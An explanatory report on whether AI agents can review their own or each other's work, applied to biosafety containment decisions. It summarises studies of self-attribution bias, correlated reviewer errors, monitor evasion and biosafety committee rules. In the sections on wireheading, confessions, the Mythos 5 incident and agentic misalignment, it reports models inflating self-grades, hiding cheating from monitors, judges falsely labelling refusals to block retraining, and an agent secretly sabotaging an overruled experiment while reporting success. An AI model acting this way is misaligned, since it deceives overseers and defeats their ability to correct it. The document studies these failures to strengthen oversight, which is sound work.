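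Suppose a developer has an agent score a fixed collection of patches written by others. Broken patches typically score 3 and working ones 9, so the developer decides to approve anything that scores at least 7. Once the agent starts judging its own patches, more of the broken ones reach 7, and the miss rate rises. Rerunning the original test will not reveal the increase, because the agent did not write the patches in it.

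Tests that use fixed examples can detect some of the bias. Khullar and colleagues also used 200 scenarios with prewritten actions, about half of them involving phishing or scam emails, and the ratings still shifted when the action appeared as the model's own. However, a good result on a fixed test is weak evidence that the bias is absent.

The experiments were limited to short, simple interactions, while laboratory and coding agents may work through hundreds of steps before anyone asks for an assessment. The researchers also left out some cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action. Those models may have been the most sensitive to the danger, so excluding them could make the bias look somewhat larger than it is.

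### Self-preference

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of others. To measure self-preference, a tester has to compare different pieces of work, and the model's own may be better. Self-attribution experiments avoid this problem because the model judges the same work each time.

An influential early paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), showed that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Later research suggests the preference is much smaller than it first appeared.

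A judge that cannot tell which answer is right has to guess, and some guesses will favour its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as bias only how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model of similar ability. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that research by Roytburg and others attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty.

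Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. They had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the 300 selections without being told which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two models that gave almost everything similar scores, the remaining self-preference averaged 0.003 of a point.

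Some favouritism returned when the selections were labelled. The researchers told each judge that a selection was its own or another language model's, and half of these labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. These averaged about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for selections labelled as another model's, regardless of who had actually made them.

This is compatible with the finding that naming the author of a patch hardly matters, because the two effects are similar in size. A gap of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Story ingredients are also a matter of taste, so a label can influence the score more than it can when there is a security flaw to find.

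A model can also find an argument more persuasive when told that it wrote the argument itself. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave models arguments against their answers, and sometimes added that the model had written the argument in an earlier session. That claim raised the share of changed answers in all seven models, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. If an agent's notes from last week contain a bad argument for a low containment level, the agent may give that argument more weight than it deserves, even in a new conversation.

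### Anthropic's self-assessment

The four researchers on the self-attribution study, two of whom worked at Anthropic, warned developers against saving money by asking a model follow-up questions about its own behaviour. Seven months later, Anthropic described a large safety system that does something very similar.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking for a safety assessment of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. Users do not see this exchange, and it does not enter the rest of the conversation, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*,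 2026).

Self-assessment takes little extra computing because Claude has already processed the conversation in order to reply. It keeps the intermediate results in a store called the KV cache, so the assessment requires only a short instruction and a few words of output. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again, along with its safety rules. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing needed, whereas some separate classifiers take nearly a quarter of a system's computing power. With the computing needed to self-assess every conversation, a classifier that uses 25% could check only about 8% of them. If it checked conversations at random, even a perfect classifier would catch about 8% of the harmful ones.

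When Claude Fable 5 assessed its own conversations, it flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. More capable models judge their own work more accurately. In a test of four model sizes reported by 凤凰网, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, presumably on a different set of conversations from the one used for the 78% figure.

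#### What the 78% measures

The 78% measures agreement with another AI model. Zhang and colleagues call that model "a stronger prompted classifier", meaning a language model that follows written instructions for spotting misuse, but do not name it in their summary. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview's assessments to train the system, but does not say whether the 78% was also measured against that model. If it was, the figure partly measures how well the system reproduces the judgments of the model it learned from.

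Suppose the method used to check Claude finds 90% of harmful conversations. If Claude finds 78% of those and none that the method misses, it finds only 70% of the total. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified. One customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, according to 凤凰网.

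Harmful conversations are presumably rare, so even with a false-positive rate of 1%, most of Claude's flags are probably wrong. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful and Claude flags 780 of them, it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, and only around 7% of its flags will be correct. This is why the priority score matters. Anthropic also groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with many serious flags to its safety staff. Self-assessment thus helps people decide where to look, which is less demanding than approving an experiment.

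#### How both findings can be true

Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge their own actions, while Claude's self-assessment mostly concerns what the user wants. If Claude refuses to write malware, it can report the request without criticising anything it has done. According to 凤凰网, the system has also recorded cases in which Claude took actions a user had not authorised. Those cases are much closer to a dual role, but the 78% and 94% figures do not measure how reliably Claude reports them.

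Training also differed. The models in the self-attribution study received no special training in rating themselves. Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate the teacher's assessments, then rewarded it for using the right format, flagging and classifying violations correctly, reporting refusals and giving a priority close to the teacher's. Anthropic gave no extra reward for lenient verdicts. The teacher was also judging another model's conversations, so its verdicts should contain less self-attribution bias for Claude to learn.

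The two studies also made different comparisons. Khullar and colleagues compared a model's judgement with what the same model could do in a new conversation. Anthropic wanted to know whether a check that takes little compute was a useful addition to its other safeguards. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.89 makes many more ranking errors than one with 0.99, but it may still be worth running if it takes almost no compute. To find out how much accuracy the shortcut loses, Anthropic could ask Fable 5 to assess the same conversations in both formats and report separately on those where Claude itself did something harmful.

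Self-assessment also inherits the teacher's blind spots, and a model that can deceive people in its reply could lie in its assessment too. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment works poorly for blocking requests immediately, because attackers can see what triggers it and try again. When used this way, it cut their success rate only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background.

### When the conversation has already misled the model

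O’Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a user who tricks Claude into helping with something dangerous may also mislead Claude's assessment of that work, because the misleading text is still in its context. O’Shei accepts that small separate classifiers understand less, but says they are isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate.

Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents provides some evidence for the first half of this argument. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic later showed the results of individual steps to separate instances of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These instances were much more likely to treat the results as signs of a real system. So the model could recognise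 the evidence, but something in the earlier context made it less likely to do so. This might have been the false statement that there was no internet access, the model's own arguments or the actions it had already taken. The experiment removed all of these at once, so it does not isolate the effect of self-attribution.

Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when investigators questioned it afterwards. It sometimes acknowledged that its actions might have had real consequences, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is awkward for self-review, since safety assessments are usually meant to inform someone else.

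The second half of O'Shei's argument is weaker, because a separate assessor can also be misled by what it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Assessing work in a new conversation therefore helps only if the assessor does not also receive the producer's mistaken arguments.

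### Rewarding a model for passing its own check

Self-review becomes much less reliable when a model gains from a favourable verdict. Africa and Ting (2025) tested an extreme case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (wireheading means taking control of the signal that measures success instead of succeeding at the task). They trained two small models to answer questions and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one version, the grade was the reward.

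Let q be the true quality of an answer and g the grade that the model gives it. An honest grader sets g equal to q. But if the reward R depends only on the grade,

R = g,

the best strategy is to set g = 1 every time, whatever the value of q. A model whose answers are worth 0.2 on average earns 0.2 per round by grading honestly and 1 by giving itself full marks. Better answers do not raise the reward once every answer gets a 1, so the model also loses its incentive to improve.

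Something similar happened when Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Its reward rose to about 0.95, but the summaries' accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, was only about 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy, accuracy was about 0.20.

Africa and Ting also tested a version in which the model graded itself but the training ignored the grade and rewarded true accuracy. On summaries, the gap between the average grade and average accuracy was about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade set the reward. Separating the grade from the reward therefore greatly reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. On arithmetic and on classifying film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap in this version was close to zero or negative.

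Choosing a containment level often calls for judgement, so it probably resembles summarising more than arithmetic. An agent rewarded only for finished plans has a similar reason to be lenient, though it could still be very good at biology. In the experiments, Mistral-7B reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so competent work did not guarantee an honest assessment. However, these were small models on three simple tasks, and larger models might either resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly.

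A developer can reward self-assessment without rewarding high marks. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), a model gives each of its answers five scores, and an outside judge scores the same answer. Part of the model's reward depends on how closely its scores match the judge's. This removes the incentive to score itself higher than the judge would, though the model will also learn to repeat the judge's mistakes. The model cannot gain by leaving out the self-evaluation, because it gets the minimum reward if the self-evaluation is unreadable, however good the answer was.

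### Confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI train a model to answer a question and then write a separate report on its own conduct, called a confession. The model earns a separate reward for honesty in the confession, and the confession does not affect the score for the answer. For example, a model that receives full marks on a programming task by cheating keeps those marks if it admits to cheating, and earns an additional reward for the admission.

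*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports low false-negative rates, meaning that the method seldom missed misbehaviour. That is encouraging, because ordinary rewards for good work give a model an incentive to hide cheating. But a method that seldom misses misbehaviour may still miss hazards. If a model wrongly concludes that a new bacterium cannot infect people, its honest confession will not mention the danger. Training also requires a person or system to judge whether each confession is honest, and a judge with the same gap in its knowledge would reward the mistaken confession.

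A confession also follows the model's own answer in the same conversation, the arrangement that produced self-attribution bias. The honesty reward may counteract some of that bias, but testers would have to check this on work the model has just done. Because confessions training changes the weights the model uses for its normal work, it could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reviewer in removable additional weights that are switched off while the model works.

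Confessions do not remove the original reward for cheating, and punishing a model for what it confesses would restore its incentive to hide cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) analyses a related problem in which a developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. The reported rate of cheating then falls, but this may be because training has reinforced cheating that the monitor cannot detect.

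Suppose a programming task is impossible, a successful cheat earns a reward of 1, and the monitor catches 30% of well-hidden cheats. Hidden cheating then earns 0.7 on average, while an honest report that the task is impossible earns nothing. A reward of 0.8 for such reports makes honesty the better choice. But it also gives the model an incentive to call a difficult task impossible, so the developer has to check some of the reports and give no reward for false ones. If the developer checks half of them, a false report earns only 0.4 on average.

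The more direct solution is to repair the task so that cheating is no longer rewarded, which also removes the reason to hide it. Honest confessions could help by showing developers which tasks need repair.

### How much of this evidence concerns biology

Almost none of these experiments involved biology. The self-attribution study mainly tested code and office work, and its only biology was in a set of 1,200 multiple-choice questions that also covered mathematics, chemistry and physics. The other experiments used story ingredients, news summaries, simple arithmetic and programming. No model had to propose an experiment and then set its containment level.

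Anthropic's self-assessment covers conversations on many subjects, and some evidence suggests it can detect kinds of misuse that were left out of its training. According to 凤凰网, Claude's ability to flag cyberattacks or financial fraud hardly fell when Anthropic removed examples of them from the training data. This is a hopeful sign for biosecurity but is less relevant to biosafety, because a well-meaning scientist who plans an experiment at too low a containment level is not misusing Claude and may give it nothing to flag.

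Biological hazards may also be harder for a model to self-assess than software faults. *S3Gym* (2026) compared agents' scores for their own actions with the results of those actions. The agents judged less reliably when the outcome depended on hidden processes or an opponent's strategy than when the effect was immediate and visible. A bacterium's hazards may be similarly hidden because it can still give a good yield, while a test can expose a broken software patch within minutes.

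Researchers could measure the bias in biology without doing any hazardous work. An agent would write proposals for ordinary experiments, because the bias might not appear if it assessed other people's. Biosafety specialists who did not know the agent's verdict would decide the proper containment level for each proposal. The agent would assess every proposal both in the original conversation and in a new one.

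## Why a second AI reviewer can repeat the first one's mistakes

A model that reviews its own work in a new conversation loses most of its bias towards that work, but it still lacks any fact it never learned. Adding a second reviewer, often another AI model, helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's, and language models make many of the same mistakes.

### The chance that both reviewers miss a hazard

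Suppose two assessors check each hazardous proposal, and the work goes ahead only if both pass it. Each has a miss rate of q. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a given hazard with probability q × q. If they tend to miss the same hazards, the probability is higher:

P(both miss) = q² + r·q(1 − q).

Here r is the correlation between the two assessors' misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both assessors miss exactly the same cases. The extra term is the covariance of their scores, where a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0. Each score has variance q(1 − q), and multiplying this by r gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the probability of a joint miss exceeds chance. When r = 1, the whole expression reduces to q, because the second assessor catches nothing that the first one missed.

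With a miss rate of 10%, the results are:

| Correlation r | Hazards that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |

A second reviewer that misses more hazards can be the better choice if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If the first reviewer misses 10% of hazards and the second independently misses 20%, then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of hazards get past both. A second reviewer that misses only 10% does better than this only if the correlation r between its misses and the first reviewer's is below about 0.11.

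Correlation matters even more when both reviewers are very good. If each misses one hazard in a thousand and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same hazard one time in a million. If r is 0.2, that rises to about 200 in a million, because the q² term is negligible and the result is roughly r times q.

Independent reviewers also stop more harmless work than identical ones. If each reviewer flags 10% of harmless proposals and either flag stops the work, two reviewers whose errors are independent stop 19% of harmless proposals, compared with 10% for two identical reviewers.

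### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and their majority answer is used. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and people are experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply.

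The case for multi-version programming assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

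Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two cases. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, which failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall, also failed on all 323.

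The programmers made the same mistakes without copying each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others checked for only one of the two angles that three points on a straight line can form. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips but leaves shared misunderstandings. If testing is the reason, heavy testing of AI reviewers could make them better while making their remaining mistakes more alike.

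The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it fails.

#### Common-cause failure

Nuclear risk analysts call the equivalent problem in hardware a common-cause failure, in which a single event or fault disables several components meant to back each other up. The 2011 tsunami caused one at the Fukushima Daiichi plant when it flooded emergency generators at several reactors.

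A simple way to include such failures in a risk calculation is the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that also disables its partner. For two components that each fail with probability q,

P(both fail) ≈ βq + (1 − β)²q².

If two pumps each fail to start once in 100 attempts, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), both pumps will fail about 11 times in 10,000 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. When failures are rare, β has almost the same effect as r in the formula for two reviewers.

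Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for the shared causes of mistakes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on separate teams to make different mistakes by chance. A laboratory could do the same with AI reviewers. In the example of the protein-making bacterium, two models from different companies might both look up the new host in the same database of microbes that infect people. If the entry is out of date, both will choose too low a containment level, and replacing one of the models will not help.

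### How similar language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of about 14,000. In the first set, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice. In the second set, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to almost every question that both got wrong.

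These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not values of r, which depends on how often both are wrong on the same question. They still matter for review, because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer would not recognise it as a mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, often most of all those from its own developer. This required no favouritism, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

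Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they do so on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For equally accurate models, κ equals r, so these two models would both be wrong on 5.5% of the questions. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect the probability each model gives to each option.

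The researchers then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The study cannot prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its capability.

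#### Stronger models

More capable models seem to agree more in their errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the stronger groups, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. In their set of 14,000 questions, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. In their other set, having the same developer had the larger association, at 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy.

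More correlated mistakes do not make strong reviewers worse than weak ones, because strong reviewers also make fewer mistakes. Suppose two weak reviewers each miss 30% of hazards, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, and two strong reviewers each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5. The weak pair lets through about 15% of hazards and the strong pair 5.5%. The danger is that people will trust the strong pair's agreement too much. Someone who assumes the two reviewers' misses are independent will expect the pair to let through only 1% of hazards, and may drop other safeguards as a result.

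The models in these two studies are now old. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a somewhat newer panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey research converts this into the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

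effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6, because the result approaches 1/0.39 as the number of judges grows. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

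Kohli estimated that panels of people would be worth about twice as many independent votes as the models. That comparison somewhat favors people, because the right answer was itself a majority vote among people and many of the questions were ambiguous. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' low number. On questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes, and in a different task with fixed right answers they were worth two.

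More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging suppresses individual judges' mistakes but cannot by itself expose a mistake that all of them endorse. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), looking for contradictions has the same weakness, because a mistake that every model makes consistently produces no contradiction.

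#### Does a different vendor help?

Using a second reviewer from a different vendor helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for the two pairs of models from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. If two reviewers each miss 10% of hazards, both would miss 4.9% of hazards at the first correlation and 4.5% at the second. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different vendors. However, the same-family average rests on only two pairs, and successive versions of one model may be much more alike than the models in those pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even judges of a different type from ordinary language models tended to be wrong in the same places.

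Song's experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is more encouraging and closer to real review work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song had 150 errors planted in them. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new sessions found 43% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57%. Calculated from the published counts, the correlation between the two models' misses is about 0.3.

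But both models missed 65 of the 150 errors, and part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from its being a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and a small, cheap model from Google did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work. Song also warns that the records of the Opus 4.6 reviews cannot be checked against the model's raw output. The result suggests that a different model can help, but how much is still uncertain.

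Opus 4.6 found much the same errors whether it reviewed in the original session or a new one, but there was less overlap when a different model did the review. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that having models review their own first verdicts made nearly all the results worse, though often only slightly.

### The evaluators of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 after a long series of safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) acknowledges several outside testers but states that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Claude models did much of the judging. Opus 4.7, the previous version, summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts to help find worrying behaviour and scored how well the new model followed the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards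 also took part in about 2,600 automated sessions that probed Opus 4.8 for misconduct.

One criticism of the evaluation was that the evaluators and the model under test came from the same family and had similar training, so agreement between them may reflect the family's consistency more than the model's safety. Anthropic had already acknowledged in the card that scores from Opus 4.7 could reflect that model's biases. It also tested whether the judge scored work higher when it was labelled as Claude's, and concluded that such favouritism had little effect on the scores.

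That test addresses only half of the criticism. A judge whose verdicts don't depend on the label can still miss a kind of misconduct that neither it nor its successor has learned to recognise. Changing the label cannot reveal this gap, because the judge will miss the misconduct under any label.

Anthropic has better replies. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran their own evaluations, although on fewer scenarios. Mythos Preview also reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and pointed out that it included no test for a model behaving well in training just to avoid being changed. A reviewer from the same family can evidently notice some of an assessment's omissions. If Kohli's figures are any guide, having a rival's model do all the judging would remove only a small part of the shared error, though it would do more to reduce Anthropic's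 conflict of interest.

Anthropic continued to use its automated audit, and in a July 2026 system card it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on that measure.

### Reviewers that recognise a problem and pass it anyway

A second reviewer may miss a problem unintentionally because it shares the first one's blind spot, or it may see the problem and decide not to report it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found models doing the latter in simulations.

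Researchers gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused instructions to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems or to support mass surveillance. The judges only had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". But the researchers also told the judges that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse such instructions.

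Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of 90 attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 74%. When the researchers reversed the threat, so that a "compliant" label would discourage refusals, the rates fell to 17% and 3%. The transcripts had not changed, so the models could clearly recognise a refusal. In some cases a judge stated the right answer in its written reasoning, objected to how the developers would use it, and then gave the other label.

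Four models from other developers gave the wrong label between 1% and 14% of the time. This is not good evidence that they are more honest judges, because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend and did not search as hard for subjects that might lead the other models to give wrong labels.

Clearer instructions made false labels much less common. When the researchers specified that even an ethical refusal counts as non-compliant, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 86% to 7%, and the other Claude models' rates fell to between 7% and 23%. Several of them often declined to give a label, which Anthropic's principles for Claude allow and which at least lets the developer know that something is wrong. In a separate test, the researchers kept the original instructions but added an explicit option to decline. Most Claude judges took it most of the time, but they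 still gave the false label in 4% to 27% of attempts.

The problem also appeared when a model carried out a whole audit before giving its verdict. With the same threat to refusals, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its audits, Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. In one report, Opus 4.6 accurately described a model refusing an instruction but then labelled the model compliant, so a person who read only the labels would have missed the refusal.

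#### Protecting another model

In another simulation, an AI agent worked for a fictional research team that planned to remove part of a model's capacity for introspection. The project leader had already overruled the agent's objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of them it did so secretly, for example by making the procedure do nothing and then reporting success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs. Many of those models did interfere openly, pausing the work without permission and telling the team.

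The researchers searched for artificial scenarios that would produce misconduct and adjusted them against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates do not predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, classified each run as secret interference, open interference or no interference, so the counts depend on an AI's judgment.

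Lynch and colleagues warn that an agent could sabotage work it objects to and its AI judge could stay silent because it shares the objection. They observed each behaviour separately but never saw the two occur together. If they did, using a judge with values similar to the agent's would raise r in the same way as using one with similar knowledge.

### Telling a blind spot from leniency

When both reviewers pass a hazard, better information helps only if they failed to recognise it. If a reviewer recognises the hazard but passes the work anyway, the developer can tighten the instructions, allow the reviewer to decline, and avoid telling it what will follow from its verdict. Withholding the consequences only partly helps, since Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 28% of the time when the researchers left out the sentence about them. The researchers found no sign that it was still considering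 the consequences in those cases. It more often reinterpreted a refusal as obedience to some higher rule.

Reversing the threat, as in that experiment, also helps diagnose why a reviewer is wrong. If a verdict changes when only its stated consequences change, the reviewer is responding to those consequences. If the verdict is wrong either way, the reviewer more likely lacks knowledge. Nobody has published such a test for biosafety verdicts, where the consequence might be a delay to a promising vaccine.

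No one has measured r for AI reviewers of biological work either, although a rough estimate would not be difficult. Suppose biosafety specialists prepare 200 proposals that each understate a hazard, and two reviewers each miss 20 of them. About two proposals will get past both reviewers if their mistakes are unrelated, and about 11 will if r is 0.5, a difference large enough to show up in a single trial.

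The same trial would provide little evidence about reviewers that almost never fail, because there would be no joint misses to count. Butler and Finelli made this argument about separately written programs at NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot establish that the programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it.

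## Review by biosafety committees

In the United States, much genetic research cannot start until an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) has agreed that it is safe. These committees review work with engineered genetic material, and every institution that does such work with support from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must have one. The rules assume that people write and read the applications. If an AI system helps with both, the committee may add much less protection than its approval suggests.

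### From application to monitoring

Human review also begins with self-review. Hosseini and colleagues explain that the scientist who leads the project makes the first risk assessment and proposes a containment level. In the example of the protein-making bacterium, the scientist would describe the new host, the gene and the procedures, and might copy the level the AI agent suggested.

The application then goes to a committee of at least five people who together have the expertise to judge it. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and represent the surrounding community and environment. The committee considers the containment level, staff training, equipment and spill plan. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy meant to replace the current rules, would require the committee to assess the risk independently. Members would have to work out the right containment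 level themselves, which is harder than checking whether the scientist's reasoning sounds plausible.

If the committee approves the work, it tells the scientist which containment level and other conditions apply. Under the draft, approval lasts at most three years, after which the scientist must resubmit the project. The committee or its staff periodically check that the laboratory is meeting the conditions. The institution must tell NIH about serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days.

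A scientist must get the committee's approval before making any change that could affect the original safety assessment. This rule is sensible for a person who changes the plan twice a year, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent that chooses its next experiment every few hours, because someone has to identify which changes need approval. If the agent does this itself, it controls when its work goes back to the committee for review.

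The committee has two outside members partly because its other members may all work for the institution that wants the research. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety specialists, told NIH that too few people are eligible and willing to fill these seats because of federal limits on how far away they can live and federal views on what looks like a conflict of interest. It wants institutions to oversee the appointments locally. That would probably fill more seats, but it would also give the institution more say over who counts as an outsider.

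### The conflict rule

Under the NIH Guidelines, a member of an institutional biosafety committee may not review or approve research in which the member "has been or expects to be engaged" or has a direct financial stake. The one exception is that a conflicted member may still give the committee information. NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) repeats both the rule and the exception. The new draft extends the rule to "any other conflict of interest".

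Suppose an AI model drafts the application for the protein project, and the committee's office uses the same model to summarise it for the members. The rule, read literally, allows this because it applies to members and the model is not one. Even if the model were a member, a summary is information, so the exception would seem to cover it.

The exception is reasonable for people because committee members know who is speaking. When a scientist explains her own project, they can allow for her enthusiasm and ask awkward questions. The model's summary, however, looks like neutral office work. If the model missed the fact that the new host can infect people with weak immune systems, the danger will be missing from the application and probably from the summary. The members would then see two documents that agree and have no reason to look further.

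The committee could treat such a summary as a statement by the applicant, label it as one and have at least one member read the full application first. Switching to another company's model would help less, since models from different vendors make many of the same mistakes. It wouldn't help at all if the second model reads only the application and the hazard isn't in it.

### Why Hosseini and colleagues want people to decide

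Hosseini and colleagues argue that biosafety committees cannot delegate risk assessment, risk mitigation or ethical judgement to AI, but they accept its help with several other tasks. Scientists could use it to check that an application contains all the required sections. Committees could use it to find similar past applications, or to compare a proposed genetic change with those in the published literature. AI could also look for overlooked issues after people have finished their review.

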